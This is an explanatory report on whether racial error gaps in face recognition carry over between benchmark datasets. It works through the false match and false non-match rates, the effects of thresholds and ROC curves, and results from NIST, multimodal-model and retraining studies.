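# Do racial gaps in face recognition persist from one benchmark dataset to another?

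## What a test of racial gaps in face recognition measures

Face recognition is the use of software to judge whether photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces to search collections of mugshots. The software often makes more mistakes on some racial groups than on others. To measure this gap, testers take a dataset of photographs in which every person has a race label (the racial or ethnic category the dataset assigns to them), run the software on it, count the errors for each group and compare. The dataset is often a benchmark, a fixed dataset and test procedure on which researchers score different models.

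The result depends on what task the software performs and on what the testers count as an error.

### From photograph to decision

A matcher is a face recognition model that turns two face images into a similarity score. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, describe the usual steps. A detector finds the face in each image, and an alignment step adjusts it to the layout that the model expects. A neural network then converts each aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the features of that face. The list usually holds 512 numbers, according to Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition*. Finally the matcher compares the two lists, most often by cosine similarity:

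similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three photographs have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), simplified to three numbers each. Each embedding has length 1, so the score for the first two photographs is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The score for the first and third is 0.48.

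The system declares a match when the similarity score is at or above a set value, called the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would match the first photograph to the second but not to the third. A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the two faces belong to one person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, warns against that reading. Some developers use scores from 0 to 1 and others use scores from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold applies only to a particular algorithm, and often only to one version of it.

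Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, since they usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard on demographic differences in biometrics, recommends that testers also use a single threshold, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

### Two kinds of error

A genuine pair is two images of the same person, and an impostor pair is two images of different people. The testers know which is which; the matcher gets only the images. If a genuine pair scores too low, perhaps because the person has aged or the lighting was poor, the system wrongly declares two different people. If two people look enough alike to the matcher, their impostor pair scores too high and the system wrongly declares a match. Each mistake has its own rate:

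- False match rate (FMR) = impostor pairs scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all impostor pairs
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = genuine pairs scoring below the threshold ÷ all genuine pairs

Take an invented test of one matcher, at one threshold, on two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs | 1,000 | 400 |
| Genuine pairs below the threshold | 20 | 4 |
| Impostor pairs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
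| Impostor pairs at or above the threshold | 60 | 48 |

Group A's FNMR is 20/1,000, or 2%, and group B's is 4/400, or 1%. Group A's false match rate is 60/100,000, or 0.06%, and group B's is 48/20,000, or 0.24%. False matches are thus four times as common per pair in group B. The table shows more false matches for group A only because the testers formed five times as many impostor pairs for it.

Which group does worse depends on the type of error. If the matcher controls a door, it turns away rightful users from group A twice as often as those from group B, but it is four times as likely to confuse two members of group B as two members of group A. Real data can show the same split. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) ran four ready-made matchers on MORPH, a dataset of police mugshots. At a fixed threshold,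 the African-American images had a higher FMR and a lower FNMR than the Caucasian ones.

A single "accuracy" figure hides this, because which group looks better depends on how the figure is calculated. Pooling all the errors in the table makes group A look better, with 80 errors in 101,000 pairs (0.08%) against 52 in 20,400 (0.25%) for group B. Giving genuine and impostor pairs equal weight makes group B look better, with an average error of 0.62% against 1.03%, even though the matcher and its scores are the same. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) criticise academic papers and press coverage for quoting accuracy without specifying the type of error.

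In some photographs, the detector finds no face to compare. Grother and colleagues give any comparison involving such an image a score of zero, which raises FNMR and lowers FMR. Other testers may drop such images, and there can be many of them. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, ran a commercial forensic system on synthetic faces, many of them degraded to look like CCTV. At its default setting, the system failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces. Changing the setting for the minimum distance between the eyes cut the failures to 3.3%. A tester who kept the default and ignored the failures would have excluded most of the hard cases.

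### Verification, identification and classification

The pair-by-pair rates above apply to verification, which compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. Identification searches one image against a gallery, the set of enrolled people the system can return.

In open-set identification, the person in the search image may not be in the gallery, so the system must be able to return nobody. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone who scores at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. This can happen because the right person scored below the threshold or ranked too low on the candidate list for anyone to check.

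A small FMR can produce a large error rate per search, because each search involves many comparisons. If comparisons were independent and each had group A's FMR of 0.06%, a search for someone who isn't in a gallery of 1,000 people would return at least one wrong person about 45% of the time (1 − 0.9994^1000). This figure is only a rough guide. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running page of test results, notes that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and testers have to measure those directly.

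Police investigators often run identification searches with no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the search image, and a human reviewer looks through them. Every search for someone who is not in the database therefore returns false candidates, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues point out that the reviewer's judgement then matters, rather than the software's gap in false positives.

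A closed-set classifier is a network that assigns every image to one identity from a fixed, built-in list. It has no threshold and cannot return "none of these", so its only possible error is picking the wrong identity, which it always does when the person is not on the list. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) observe in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that most research on identification has assumed that everyone in the search images is enrolled, an assumption that cannot be relied on in a real system.

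The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because developers commonly train matchers as closed-set classifiers. The network learns to sort the training photographs by person, which pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. The developers then discard the list of names and keep the part that produces embeddings, which works on people who weren't in the training photographs. Papers also use the terms loosely. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), a study of software that monitors students during remote exams, uses the term "classifiers" throughout but tests them by verification and reports FMR and FNMR.

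To compare datasets, a tester can run the same matcher on each one without changing it. But a closed-set classifier can identify only people in its training data, so a dataset of new people requires at least partial retraining. Any change in the errors may then come from the retraining or from the new photographs.

Recognising a person is also a separate task from classifying them by a trait such as gender. A gender classifier takes a single photograph and outputs a category, and it makes an error when that category disagrees with the photograph's label. It never compares two faces, so it has no FMR or FNMR. Race classifiers work in the same way, and some dataset builders use them to assign race labels. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers and found error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% on darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned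 men. It did not test recognition, but Grother and colleagues note that people have widely cited it as evidence that recognition is biased.

### Gaps and rankings

A gap can be measured as the difference or the ratio between two groups' error rates, and the choice can change which gap looks larger. In the invented test above, the FNMR gap is larger by difference (one percentage point, against 0.18 for FMR), but the FMR gap is larger by ratio (a factor of four, against two for FNMR). Ratios suit false matches because operators set thresholds to make them very rare. Among the 189 algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested, FMRs often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while FNMRs often varied by factors below three. But a large ratio can still be a small difference. FMRs of 0.001% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 100 but by less than 0.1 percentage points.

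A ranking is the order of groups from lowest to highest error on a stated measure. The size of a gap and the ranking can change independently. Suppose a matcher has an FNMR of 1% on group A and 2% on group B in one dataset, and 1% and 6% in the next. The gap has grown from one percentage point to five, but group B has the higher FNMR in both. Now suppose the rates are 2.0% and 2.1% in the first dataset, and 2.1% and 2.0% in the second. The ranking has reversed, but the gap is only 0.1 percentage points in each dataset, and a handful of photographs might account for the whole change.

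Single-number summaries cannot show this kind of reversal. ISO/IEC 19795-10 prescribes the Gini coefficient, which averages the differences in error rate between all pairs of groups and scales the result by the mean rate. It is zero when every group has the same rate and rises with inequality. In the second example, the coefficient is the same for both datasets because it does not depend on which group has which rate.

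Larger reversals do occur in real tests. Geradts also ran open-source matchers, without retraining them, on two public datasets of real faces, BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) and RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild). The figures below give each group's FMR as a multiple of the dataset average, at an overall FMR of one in a thousand, averaged over six matchers.

| Race label (BFW / RFW) | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
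| Indian / Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian / Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black / African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White / Caucasian | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The same group has the fewest false matches on both BFW and RFW, by a wide margin, but Indian faces have the most on BFW and African faces have the most on RFW. Black faces, the BFW category closest to RFW's African, have fewer false matches than the BFW average. These figures are averages over matchers, so they do not show that any particular matcher ranked the groups differently on the two datasets. Grother and colleagues refuse to average over algorithms because a real installation typically runs just one.

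Grother and colleagues found a similar change in false negative rates between datasets, again without retraining the algorithms. In US mugshots, the rates were higher for Asian and American Indian people than for white and African American people. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The categories also differ, because the mugshots came with race labels and the border photographs only with a country of birth. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure accuracy on the images their system will handle, but many owners will have only published benchmark results when they choose a product. If a model does worst on one group in one dataset, those owners have to decide what they can infer from that about another dataset or a real site.

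## What happens when models are tested on more than one dataset

If a model stays the same and its errors change from one dataset to the next, the cause must lie in the photographs, the people, the labels or the way the testers scored the results. NIST's 2019 study allows this comparison on a large scale. Grother and colleagues took algorithms from 99 developers, most of them companies, and ran them exactly as submitted, with no retraining. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from four collections that US government agencies hold:

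- mugshots taken in the United States
- photographs from people applying for immigration benefits ("application photos")
- visa photographs, which served to study the effect of age
- photographs of travellers entering the country ("border photos")

The first three collections mostly meet portrait photography standards, but the border photos often do not, because officers take them quickly and in difficult light. Many of the border photos have low contrast, cropped faces or heads turned away from the camera.

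The mugshots are labeled by race as American Indian, Asian, Black or White. The other collections record only country of birth. To use country as a rough proxy for race, Grother and colleagues kept 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration and grouped them into seven regions. "Black" in the mugshots and "West Africa" in the application photos therefore describe overlapping but different populations.

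### False matches

Grother and colleagues used mugshots to set a threshold for each of 126 verification algorithms, aiming for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%. They then applied those thresholds to 195 billion impostor pairs of application photos. Most algorithms came close to the intended rate on people from Eastern Europe. The FMR was often about 100 times higher on East Africans and between 10 and 100 times higher on West Africans. It was usually high for East Asians too.

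On the mugshots, they set the threshold so that 0.01% of impostor pairs of white men would match, and compared people only with others of the same sex and race. American Indians had the highest false match rate (FMR). With Imperial-002, one of the more accurate algorithms, the FMR for American Indian women was 68 times that for white men, and the FMR for American Indian men was 47 times as high. With many algorithms, Asian and Black women had FMRs around ten times that of white men. The ranking of the groups with higher FMRs than white people varied by sex and algorithm.

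For most algorithms, white people had the fewest false matches in the mugshots and Eastern Europeans had the fewest in the application photos, so the low end of the ranking was consistent across the two datasets. The high end is harder to compare because the application photos have no American Indian category and the mugshots have no separate category for Somalis, who had the highest false match rate of any nationality on almost every algorithm.

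Tests on other datasets support the finding that white faces consistently have the fewest false matches. In Geradts's test, white faces on BFW and Caucasian faces on RFW had the fewest, although the group with the most false matches differed between the two datasets. Grother and colleagues also cite a study by Cavazos and colleagues, who ran four algorithms on another dataset, the GBU challenge images, and found about ten times as many false matches for Asians as for Caucasians.

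Some algorithms developed in China are an exception. The table below compares Imperial-002 with Yitu-003, from a Chinese company, on the same application photos of men aged 35 to 50. It shows false matches per million impostor pairs of men born in the same country. The figures are converted from the logarithms that Grother and colleagues report.

| Country of birth | Imperial-002 | Yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
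| Poland | 34 | 32 |
| India | 260 | 45 |
| Nigeria | 470 | 110 |
| China | 1,000 | 30 |
| Philippines | 1,300 | 300 |
| Somalia | 6,800 | 2,500 |

Chinese men have about 30 times as many false matches as Polish men with Imperial-002, but slightly fewer than Polish men with Yitu-003. The other five countries stay in the same order, although most of the gaps are much smaller with Yitu-003. Somali men still have nearly 80 times the Polish rate.

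Yitu-003 also had a smaller gap on another dataset, the mugshots, where it reduced the elevated FMR of Asian and Black women. Algorithms from Megvii, Dahua and several other Chinese developers had unusually low FMRs on East Asian faces. But other Chinese algorithms, including accurate ones from Sensetime and Deepglint, showed the usual increase, so a buyer cannot infer the ranking from the developer's location. Training data is a plausible explanation, since Yitu said in 2017 that it had trained on roughly a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, but Grother and colleagues did not test the cause.

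They also considered whether the Somali result might be an error. It rests on 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 men. Duplicate records, in which one person appears under two names, could create apparent false matches but would be unlikely to explain why Somali faces also matched Ethiopian faces so often. Headwear cannot explain the result either, at least for men, who almost never wore any in the photographs.

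A gap can also persist while the overall error rate changes. When Grother and colleagues applied the mugshot threshold to application photos, three algorithms (SIAT-004, PSL-001 and Sensetime-002) had high false match rates for nearly every pair of countries, evidently because impostor pairs scored higher on application photos than on mugshots. Yet the differences between countries followed the same pattern as for many other algorithms. Someone who switched one of these algorithms to a new type of photograph could therefore have correctly predicted which groups would have the most false matches but badly misjudged how many there would be.

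False matches also differed consistently by sex and age. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men in the application photos, and the gap was smaller in the mugshots. The youngest and oldest people had more false matches than middle-aged adults across datasets and algorithms.

Most, but not all, of the gaps found in verification also appeared in identification searches. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. A search algorithm can use the whole gallery to adjust its results, which a verification algorithm comparing two images cannot do.

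### False non-matches

The ranking for false non-matches was much less stable. In the mugshots, where Black and white people generally had lower FNMRs than the other two groups, Black people had the lowest of all. Grother and colleagues give Imperial-002's rates at a single strict threshold:

| FNMR on mugshots | American Indian | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.70% | 1.43% | 0.36% | 0.77% |
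| Men | 1.21% | 0.51% | 0.21% | 0.62% |

Even within this dataset, the ranking depends on sex. Asian women have a higher FNMR than white women, but Asian men have a lower one than white men. Black people have the lowest rate in both rows. At the same threshold, Black women also had more false matches than white women. Krishnapriya and colleagues found the same combination of a lower FNMR and more false matches on MORPH with other matchers.

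When Grother and colleagues compared people's application photos with their border photos, false non-match rates (FNMRs) were highest for Africa and the Caribbean, followed by Eastern Europe, which had higher rates than East Asia. In the mugshot results, Black people had the lowest FNMR, and White people had a lower FNMR than Asian people. Both results were reversed in the border comparison for the regional groups closest to "Black" and "White".

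The size of the gap changed less. For the more accurate algorithms, the border rates were low and differed between countries by a factor of two or three. Visionlabs-007, the most accurate algorithm on these photographs, had FNMRs below 1% for every group except Liberian and Somali women under 45, whose rates were below 1.4%.

A change of categories could explain some of the reversal, because a Black American in a mugshot and a traveller born in Kenya belong to different populations. But a third test, which compared application photos with each other, used the same countries of birth as the border test, and its FNMRs were so low that Grother and colleagues had difficulty measuring any gap. Poor photographs are therefore a more likely explanation than country of birth alone for the high African and Caribbean rates at the border. Grother and colleagues saw dark-skinned faces underexposed against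 bright backgrounds in the border photos, but not in the mugshots. However, they did not measure exposure, and they warn that the mugshot ranking might itself reflect the time between each person's photographs.

The false non-match rate (FNMR) was also less consistent by sex. Women usually had the higher rate, but in the border test, men from Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica had a higher rate than women from those countries.

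When NIST published the study, it said that accuracy across groups depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. How well results on one dataset predicted results on another also depended on the type of error. For most of these algorithms, a high FMR on African or East Asian faces in one government dataset predicted a high FMR in the other. However, a low FNMR on Black faces in mugshots did not reliably predict a low FNMR at the border.

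### NIST's results in 2026

NIST has continued the tests as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the September 2026 update of the verification results changed which algorithms lead the benchmarks, but that demographic disparities persisted. The gaps are therefore not confined to the algorithms of 2019.

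NIST's demographics page lists each algorithm's lowest and highest FNMR across regions of birth, and the ratio between them. It also gives the highest rate divided by the arithmetic mean of all the regions' rates, and by their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n rates). If any of these three ratios is 1, every region has the same FNMR.

The men's rates in the mugshot table above illustrate these measures, although they are grouped by race label rather than region. Imperial-002's highest rate, 1.21%, is 5.8 times its lowest, 0.21%. It is 1.9 times the arithmetic mean and 2.3 times the geometric mean. The first ratio depends on only two groups, so one unusually low rate can make it large. The other two use every group's rate and are less sensitive to the lowest.

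None of these ratios identifies the worst group, so an algorithm that does worst on East Africans can have the same score as one that does worst on East Asians. A buyer who wants to know whether a ranking has persisted must look up the separate rates for each region. The page groups people by region of birth, so its groups do not correspond exactly to the race labels in BFW, RFW or a buyer's own records.

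### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so a user can ask them whether two photographs show the same person. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open-source models on two datasets without retraining them. They showed each model two faces and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both were the same person, then used the answer as the similarity score. One model produced only two distinct scores, so they dropped it and analysed the other eight.

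The datasets were RFW, which has 6,000 pairs for each of its four groups, and IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames. IJB-C lacks the labels the study needed, so Öztürk and colleagues added the labels African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. RFW calls its corresponding groups African, Caucasian, Asian and Indian.

They report the equal error rate (EER) for each group. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Because each group's EER uses its own threshold, it measures how well a model separates genuine from impostor pairs within that group, not the errors that a system with one threshold for everyone would make.

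| EER (%) | IJB-C African | IJB-C Caucasian | IJB-C East Asian | IJB-C South Asian | RFW African | RFW Caucasian | RFW Asian | RFW Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 35.3 | 27.9 | 21.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.3 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 39.6 | 34.6 | 24.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 32.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 8.8 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 29.0 | 34.6 |
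| Valley2 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.6 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 23.5 | 49.0 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 32.7 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 29.8 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 53.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

Caucasian faces had the highest EER in five of the eight models on IJB-C, but African faces had the highest in all eight on RFW. Idefics3-8B did best on African faces in IJB-C and worst on them in RFW. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis1.5-8B had the same worst group on both datasets, and no model had the same ranking of all four groups on both.

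The IJB-C rankings rest on much less data than the RFW rankings they appear to contradict, so they are much less reliable. Because the models were slow to run, Öztürk and colleagues sampled 10,000 comparisons, with about 670 between African faces and 5,000 between Caucasian faces. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 0.88 percentage points lower on African than on Caucasian faces, a difference of only about six comparisons in 670. On RFW, its EER was 7.4 points higher on African faces, a difference of more than 400 pairs in 6,000.

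How much the gap grew from IJB-C to RFW depends partly on how it is measured. FaceLLM-8B's highest and lowest group equal error rates differed by 1.6 percentage points on IJB-C and by 14 points on RFW. The ratio between them rose only from 1.4 to 1.7, because errors rose steeply for every group. The ratio grew more for false match rates, which Öztürk and colleagues measured at a single threshold for all groups, set separately for each dataset. FaceLLM-8B's highest group false match rate was about 1.5 times its lowest on IJB-C (5.8% against 3.8%) and 4.8 times its lowest on RFW (61% against 13%).

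A small gap can also mean that a model fails equally for everyone. Ovis1.5-8B had one of the smaller gaps on RFW, but its overall EER there was 49%, about the same as random guessing.

Öztürk and colleagues attribute the general rise in errors to the number of images per person. Their method averages the scores from every available image, and IJB-C had an average of about 20 images per person, compared with fewer than four in RFW. This explains why RFW was harder overall, but not why it was hardest for African faces.

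The relative quality of the models did carry over. FaceLLM-8B, the only one specialised for faces, had the lowest overall EER on both datasets, and the same two models had the highest. On RFW, seven of the eight models did worst on African faces and best on Asian faces. Geradts's conventional matchers likewise had the most false matches on RFW's African faces. The ranking of racial groups was thus more consistent between models on RFW than it was between IJB-C and RFW for any one model.

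These models have only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Öztürk and colleagues consider current multimodal models too slow and inaccurate for practical face verification. The results are evidence that a fixed model's ranking can change, but weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial matchers.

### Models retrained for each dataset

In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) asked whose photographs a developer should add to the training data when a model does badly on one racial group, and whether the answer is the same on every dataset.

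Because new models were trained from scratch for each dataset, the results can show whether a finding about training holds when the experiment is repeated on another dataset, but not whether a fixed model's racial gap persists across datasets.

| | BFW | BUPT / RFW | VMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race labels | Asian, Black, Indian, White | African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian | African American, Asian Indian, Caucasian Latin, East Asian |
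| People per group for training | 180 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Images per person | 25 | 18 | 108 |
| People per group for testing | 20 | 3,000 | 24 |

The team that built RFW also built BUPT, a training dataset to accompany it. VMER adds race labels to VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs that BFW also draws from.

Hong and colleagues began each experiment with training photographs of people from one group, such as 200 African American people. They then added people from a second group, say 50 East Asian people at a time, and retrained the model after each addition. In some runs they added more people from the original group for comparison. They repeated this for the different pairings of groups and for three model designs (SE-ResNet, CenterLoss and SphereFace).

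Accuracy for each test group was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Using AUC avoids choosing a threshold, but two groups with the same AUC can have very different false match rates at the threshold a system uses.

One result did not carry over between datasets. On VMER, the best way to improve a group's AUC was to add photographs of people from that group. On BUPT, adding photographs of African or Caucasian people helped every group the most, including Asian and Indian people. A developer who had studied only BUPT might have concluded that it matters little whether training data represents Asian people, but the results on VMER contradict that.

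The reason is unclear. In many of BUPT's Asian and Indian training photographs, faces fill more of the frame than in the test photographs, which might make those training photographs less useful. But the pattern remained when Hong and colleagues controlled for this. VMER and BFW had only 24 and 20 test subjects per group, so a few unusual people could affect the results on those datasets far more than the results on RFW.

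Several other results held on all three datasets and with all three model designs:

- Adding photographs of any group improved the AUC of every group.
- When a group had the lowest AUC at the start, adding its own photographs improved it the most.
- Adding photographs of the group with the highest AUC widened the gap, even though it made no group worse.

Testers can easily miss changes in racial gaps when they report only overall accuracy. On BUPT, African faces started with the lowest AUC and Caucasian faces with the highest. Adding African photographs to the training data narrowed the gap, and adding Caucasian photographs widened it, even when the model had not previously trained on any Caucasian faces.

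The second result is the most useful to a developer because it held across datasets that differed in labels, size and source. But to use it, the developer needs to know which group has the worst results, and a ranking from someone else's benchmark may not show that.

### A parallel from gender classification

*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between men and women in gender classifiers, so its results don't directly measure racial gaps in matching. They do show that the choice of test photographs can change the apparent direction of a bias.

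The researchers trained or fine-tuned ten models on the Adience dataset, pairing them with several loss functions (formulas that score a model's mistakes during training). They then tested each resulting model on seven other datasets without further training. Four of these datasets had equal numbers of men and women, including CelebSET (1,600 photographs of Hollywood celebrities) and FARFace (1,862 photographs of cricketers, more than half of them from the Global South). The models were less accurate on men in CelebSET and less accurate on women in FARFace, regardless of model design or loss function.

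CelebSET and FARFace were not equivalent tests even with the number of men and women balanced, because their photographs differed in who they showed, where they came from and how they were taken.

Jaiswal and colleagues also tested a gender classifier that other researchers had trained on FairFace, a dataset meant to reduce bias. Before any fine-tuning, the gap in its accuracy between men and women was 0.13 percentage points on CelebSET, or about one photograph, but 16.4 points on FARFace. Anyone auditing the classifier on CelebSET alone would have found almost no gender bias. The researchers suspect that some of their larger models did well on CelebSET because its celebrities had appeared in the models' earlier training data, which is a risk with any test that uses famous people.

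As with RFW, the direction of the gap varied more by dataset than by model. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but their gaps still differed in direction between CelebSET and FARFace.

### Which gaps and rankings held

In the table below, "gap" means the size of the difference between groups, and "ranking" means the order of the groups. Where datasets use different categories, the table compares the closest ones.

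| Study | Models | Datasets | Measure | Gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grother and colleagues | 126 fixed algorithms | Mugshots; application photos | FMR | Held for most algorithms, often at a factor of 10 or more | Low end held for most algorithms; high end not testable |
| Grother and colleagues | 52 fixed algorithms | Mugshots; application photos against border photos | FNMR | Held, usually at a factor of three or less | Changed |
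| Geradts | Six fixed matchers, averaged | BFW; RFW | FMR | Held, at a factor of about 10 on BFW and 13 on RFW | Low end held; high end changed |
| Öztürk and colleagues | Eight fixed multimodal models | IJB-C; RFW | EER | Changed: larger difference on RFW in seven models | Changed in all eight; worst group changed in six |
| Hong and colleagues | Three designs, retrained for each dataset | BFW; BUPT/RFW; VMER | AUC | Not testable | Not testable |
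| Jaiswal and colleagues | Gender classifiers, fixed after training | CelebSET; FARFace | Accuracy by gender | Changed | Changed: reversed |

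## Choosing the error measure and the threshold

The studies above counted errors in different ways. Some used one threshold for everyone, and others gave each group its own threshold or used none. These choices can change which group appears to fare worst, even when the matcher and the photographs stay the same.

In an invented example, a matcher's scores follow normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. For group X, impostor pairs score 0.10 on average and genuine pairs score 0.70. For group Y, the averages are 0.00 and 0.60. Both averages are 0.10 lower for group Y, so the matcher separates genuine from impostor pairs equally well in both groups.

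With the threshold at 0.40, group X's average impostor score is three standard deviations below it. Because 0.135% of a normal distribution lies more than three standard deviations above its mean, X's FMR is 0.135%. Group Y's average impostor score is four standard deviations below the threshold, so its FMR is 0.003%. For genuine pairs, X's average score is three standard deviations above the threshold and Y's is two, so their FNMRs are 0.135% and 2.28%, respectively. The table adds two lower thresholds. Accuracy means the share of correct decisions when half the pairs are genuine.

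| Threshold | FMR, X | FMR, Y | FNMR, X | FNMR, Y | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.28% | 0.135% | 0.003% | 0.135% | 98.86% | 99.87% |
| 0.35 | 0.62% | 0.023% | 0.023% | 0.62% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| 0.40 | 0.135% | 0.003% | 0.135% | 2.28% | 99.87% | 98.86% |

Group X has more false matches at every threshold, and group Y has more false non-matches. Accuracy is higher for Y at a threshold of 0.30, higher for X at 0.40, and equal at 0.35. Two testers with the same scores could therefore publish opposite rankings without either making a calculation error.

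### Why ROC curves hide the difference

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true match rate (1 − FNMR) against the FMR at every possible threshold. Points further up the curve correspond to lower thresholds, which produce more matches, both right and wrong. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve shows the same information with FNMR in place of the true match rate.

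ROC curves work well for comparing two matchers on the same photographs. If both have an FMR of 0.1%, the one with the higher curve rejects fewer genuine pairs. ROC curves cause problems when testers draw one per group for a single matcher.

In the invented example, X's curve passes through an FMR of 0.135% and a true match rate of 99.865%, which X reaches at a threshold of 0.40. Y's curve passes through the same point, but Y reaches it at 0.30. The two curves coincide everywhere else too, because in both groups the average genuine score is six standard deviations above the average impostor score:

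true match rate = Φ(6 + Φ⁻¹(FMR))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The threshold no longer appears in the formula. A system set to 0.40 rejects genuine pairs from Y 17 times as often as those from X, even though the graph makes the matcher appear to treat the groups alike.

A group can even have the better curve but a higher FNMR at a shared threshold. Suppose Y's average genuine score rises from 0.60 to 0.62. At an FMR of 0.135%, Y's FNMR is now 0.07%, about half of X's. But at the shared threshold of 0.40, Y's FNMR is 1.39%, still ten times X's.

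*Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) made the same point with simulated scores for three groups in two systems. The groups' scores lined up in the first system and were shifted relative to each other in the second. All six DET curves, one per group in each system, overlapped. Yet at a single threshold meant to give an FMR of 0.1%, the first system had an FNMR of 0.3% for every group, while the second had FNMRs of 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.1%.

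Numbers taken from separate curves have the same weakness. Hong and colleagues used the AUC, the area under an ROC curve, and Öztürk and colleagues reported the EER, one point on such a curve.

### Four matchers on MORPH

Krishnapriya and colleagues found this problem in real scores. They ran four matchers, without retraining them, on MORPH mugshots: 42,620 images of 10,350 African-American people and 10,611 images of 2,769 Caucasian people. Two matchers were commercial products, which the paper calls COTS-A and COTS-B ("commercial off-the-shelf") because their licences did not allow them to be named. The other two, VGG and ResNet, were published neural networks.

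| Matcher | Higher FMR at a shared threshold | Higher FNMR at a shared threshold | Better ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTS-A | African-American | Caucasian | Caucasian |
| VGG | African-American | Caucasian | Caucasian |
| COTS-B | African-American | Caucasian | African-American |
| ResNet | African-American | Caucasian | African-American |

The fixed-threshold results agree for all four matchers, and the ROC results split two against two. (COTS-A's FNMR ranking did flip around a score of 0.5, but few genuine pairs scored that low and no operator would set a threshold there.)

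African-American pairs, both genuine and impostor, tended to score higher than Caucasian pairs, just as group X's pairs score higher than group Y's. To give both groups an FMR of 1 in 10,000, Krishnapriya and colleagues had to use a higher threshold for African-American faces, which raised that group's FNMR. The increase outweighed the group's original advantage in FNMR with COTS-A and VGG, but not with COTS-B and ResNet.

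Earlier studies, which used older matchers than COTS-B and ResNet, had generally found worse ROC results for African-American or Black faces than for Caucasian or white ones. At a fixed threshold the bias had not reversed, though someone who followed only the ROC results might have concluded that newer technology had reversed it.

ResNet separated genuine from impostor pairs about equally well in both groups, but its error rates at a shared threshold still differed. The average genuine and impostor scores were 6.69 standard deviations apart for African-American faces and 6.59 for Caucasian faces (the distance is 6 for both groups in the invented example). This measure assumes bell-shaped distributions, which ResNet's scores only roughly followed. Krishnapriya and colleagues estimated that ResNet's training data had five or six Caucasian people for every African-American person, so equal separation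 did not require balanced training data.

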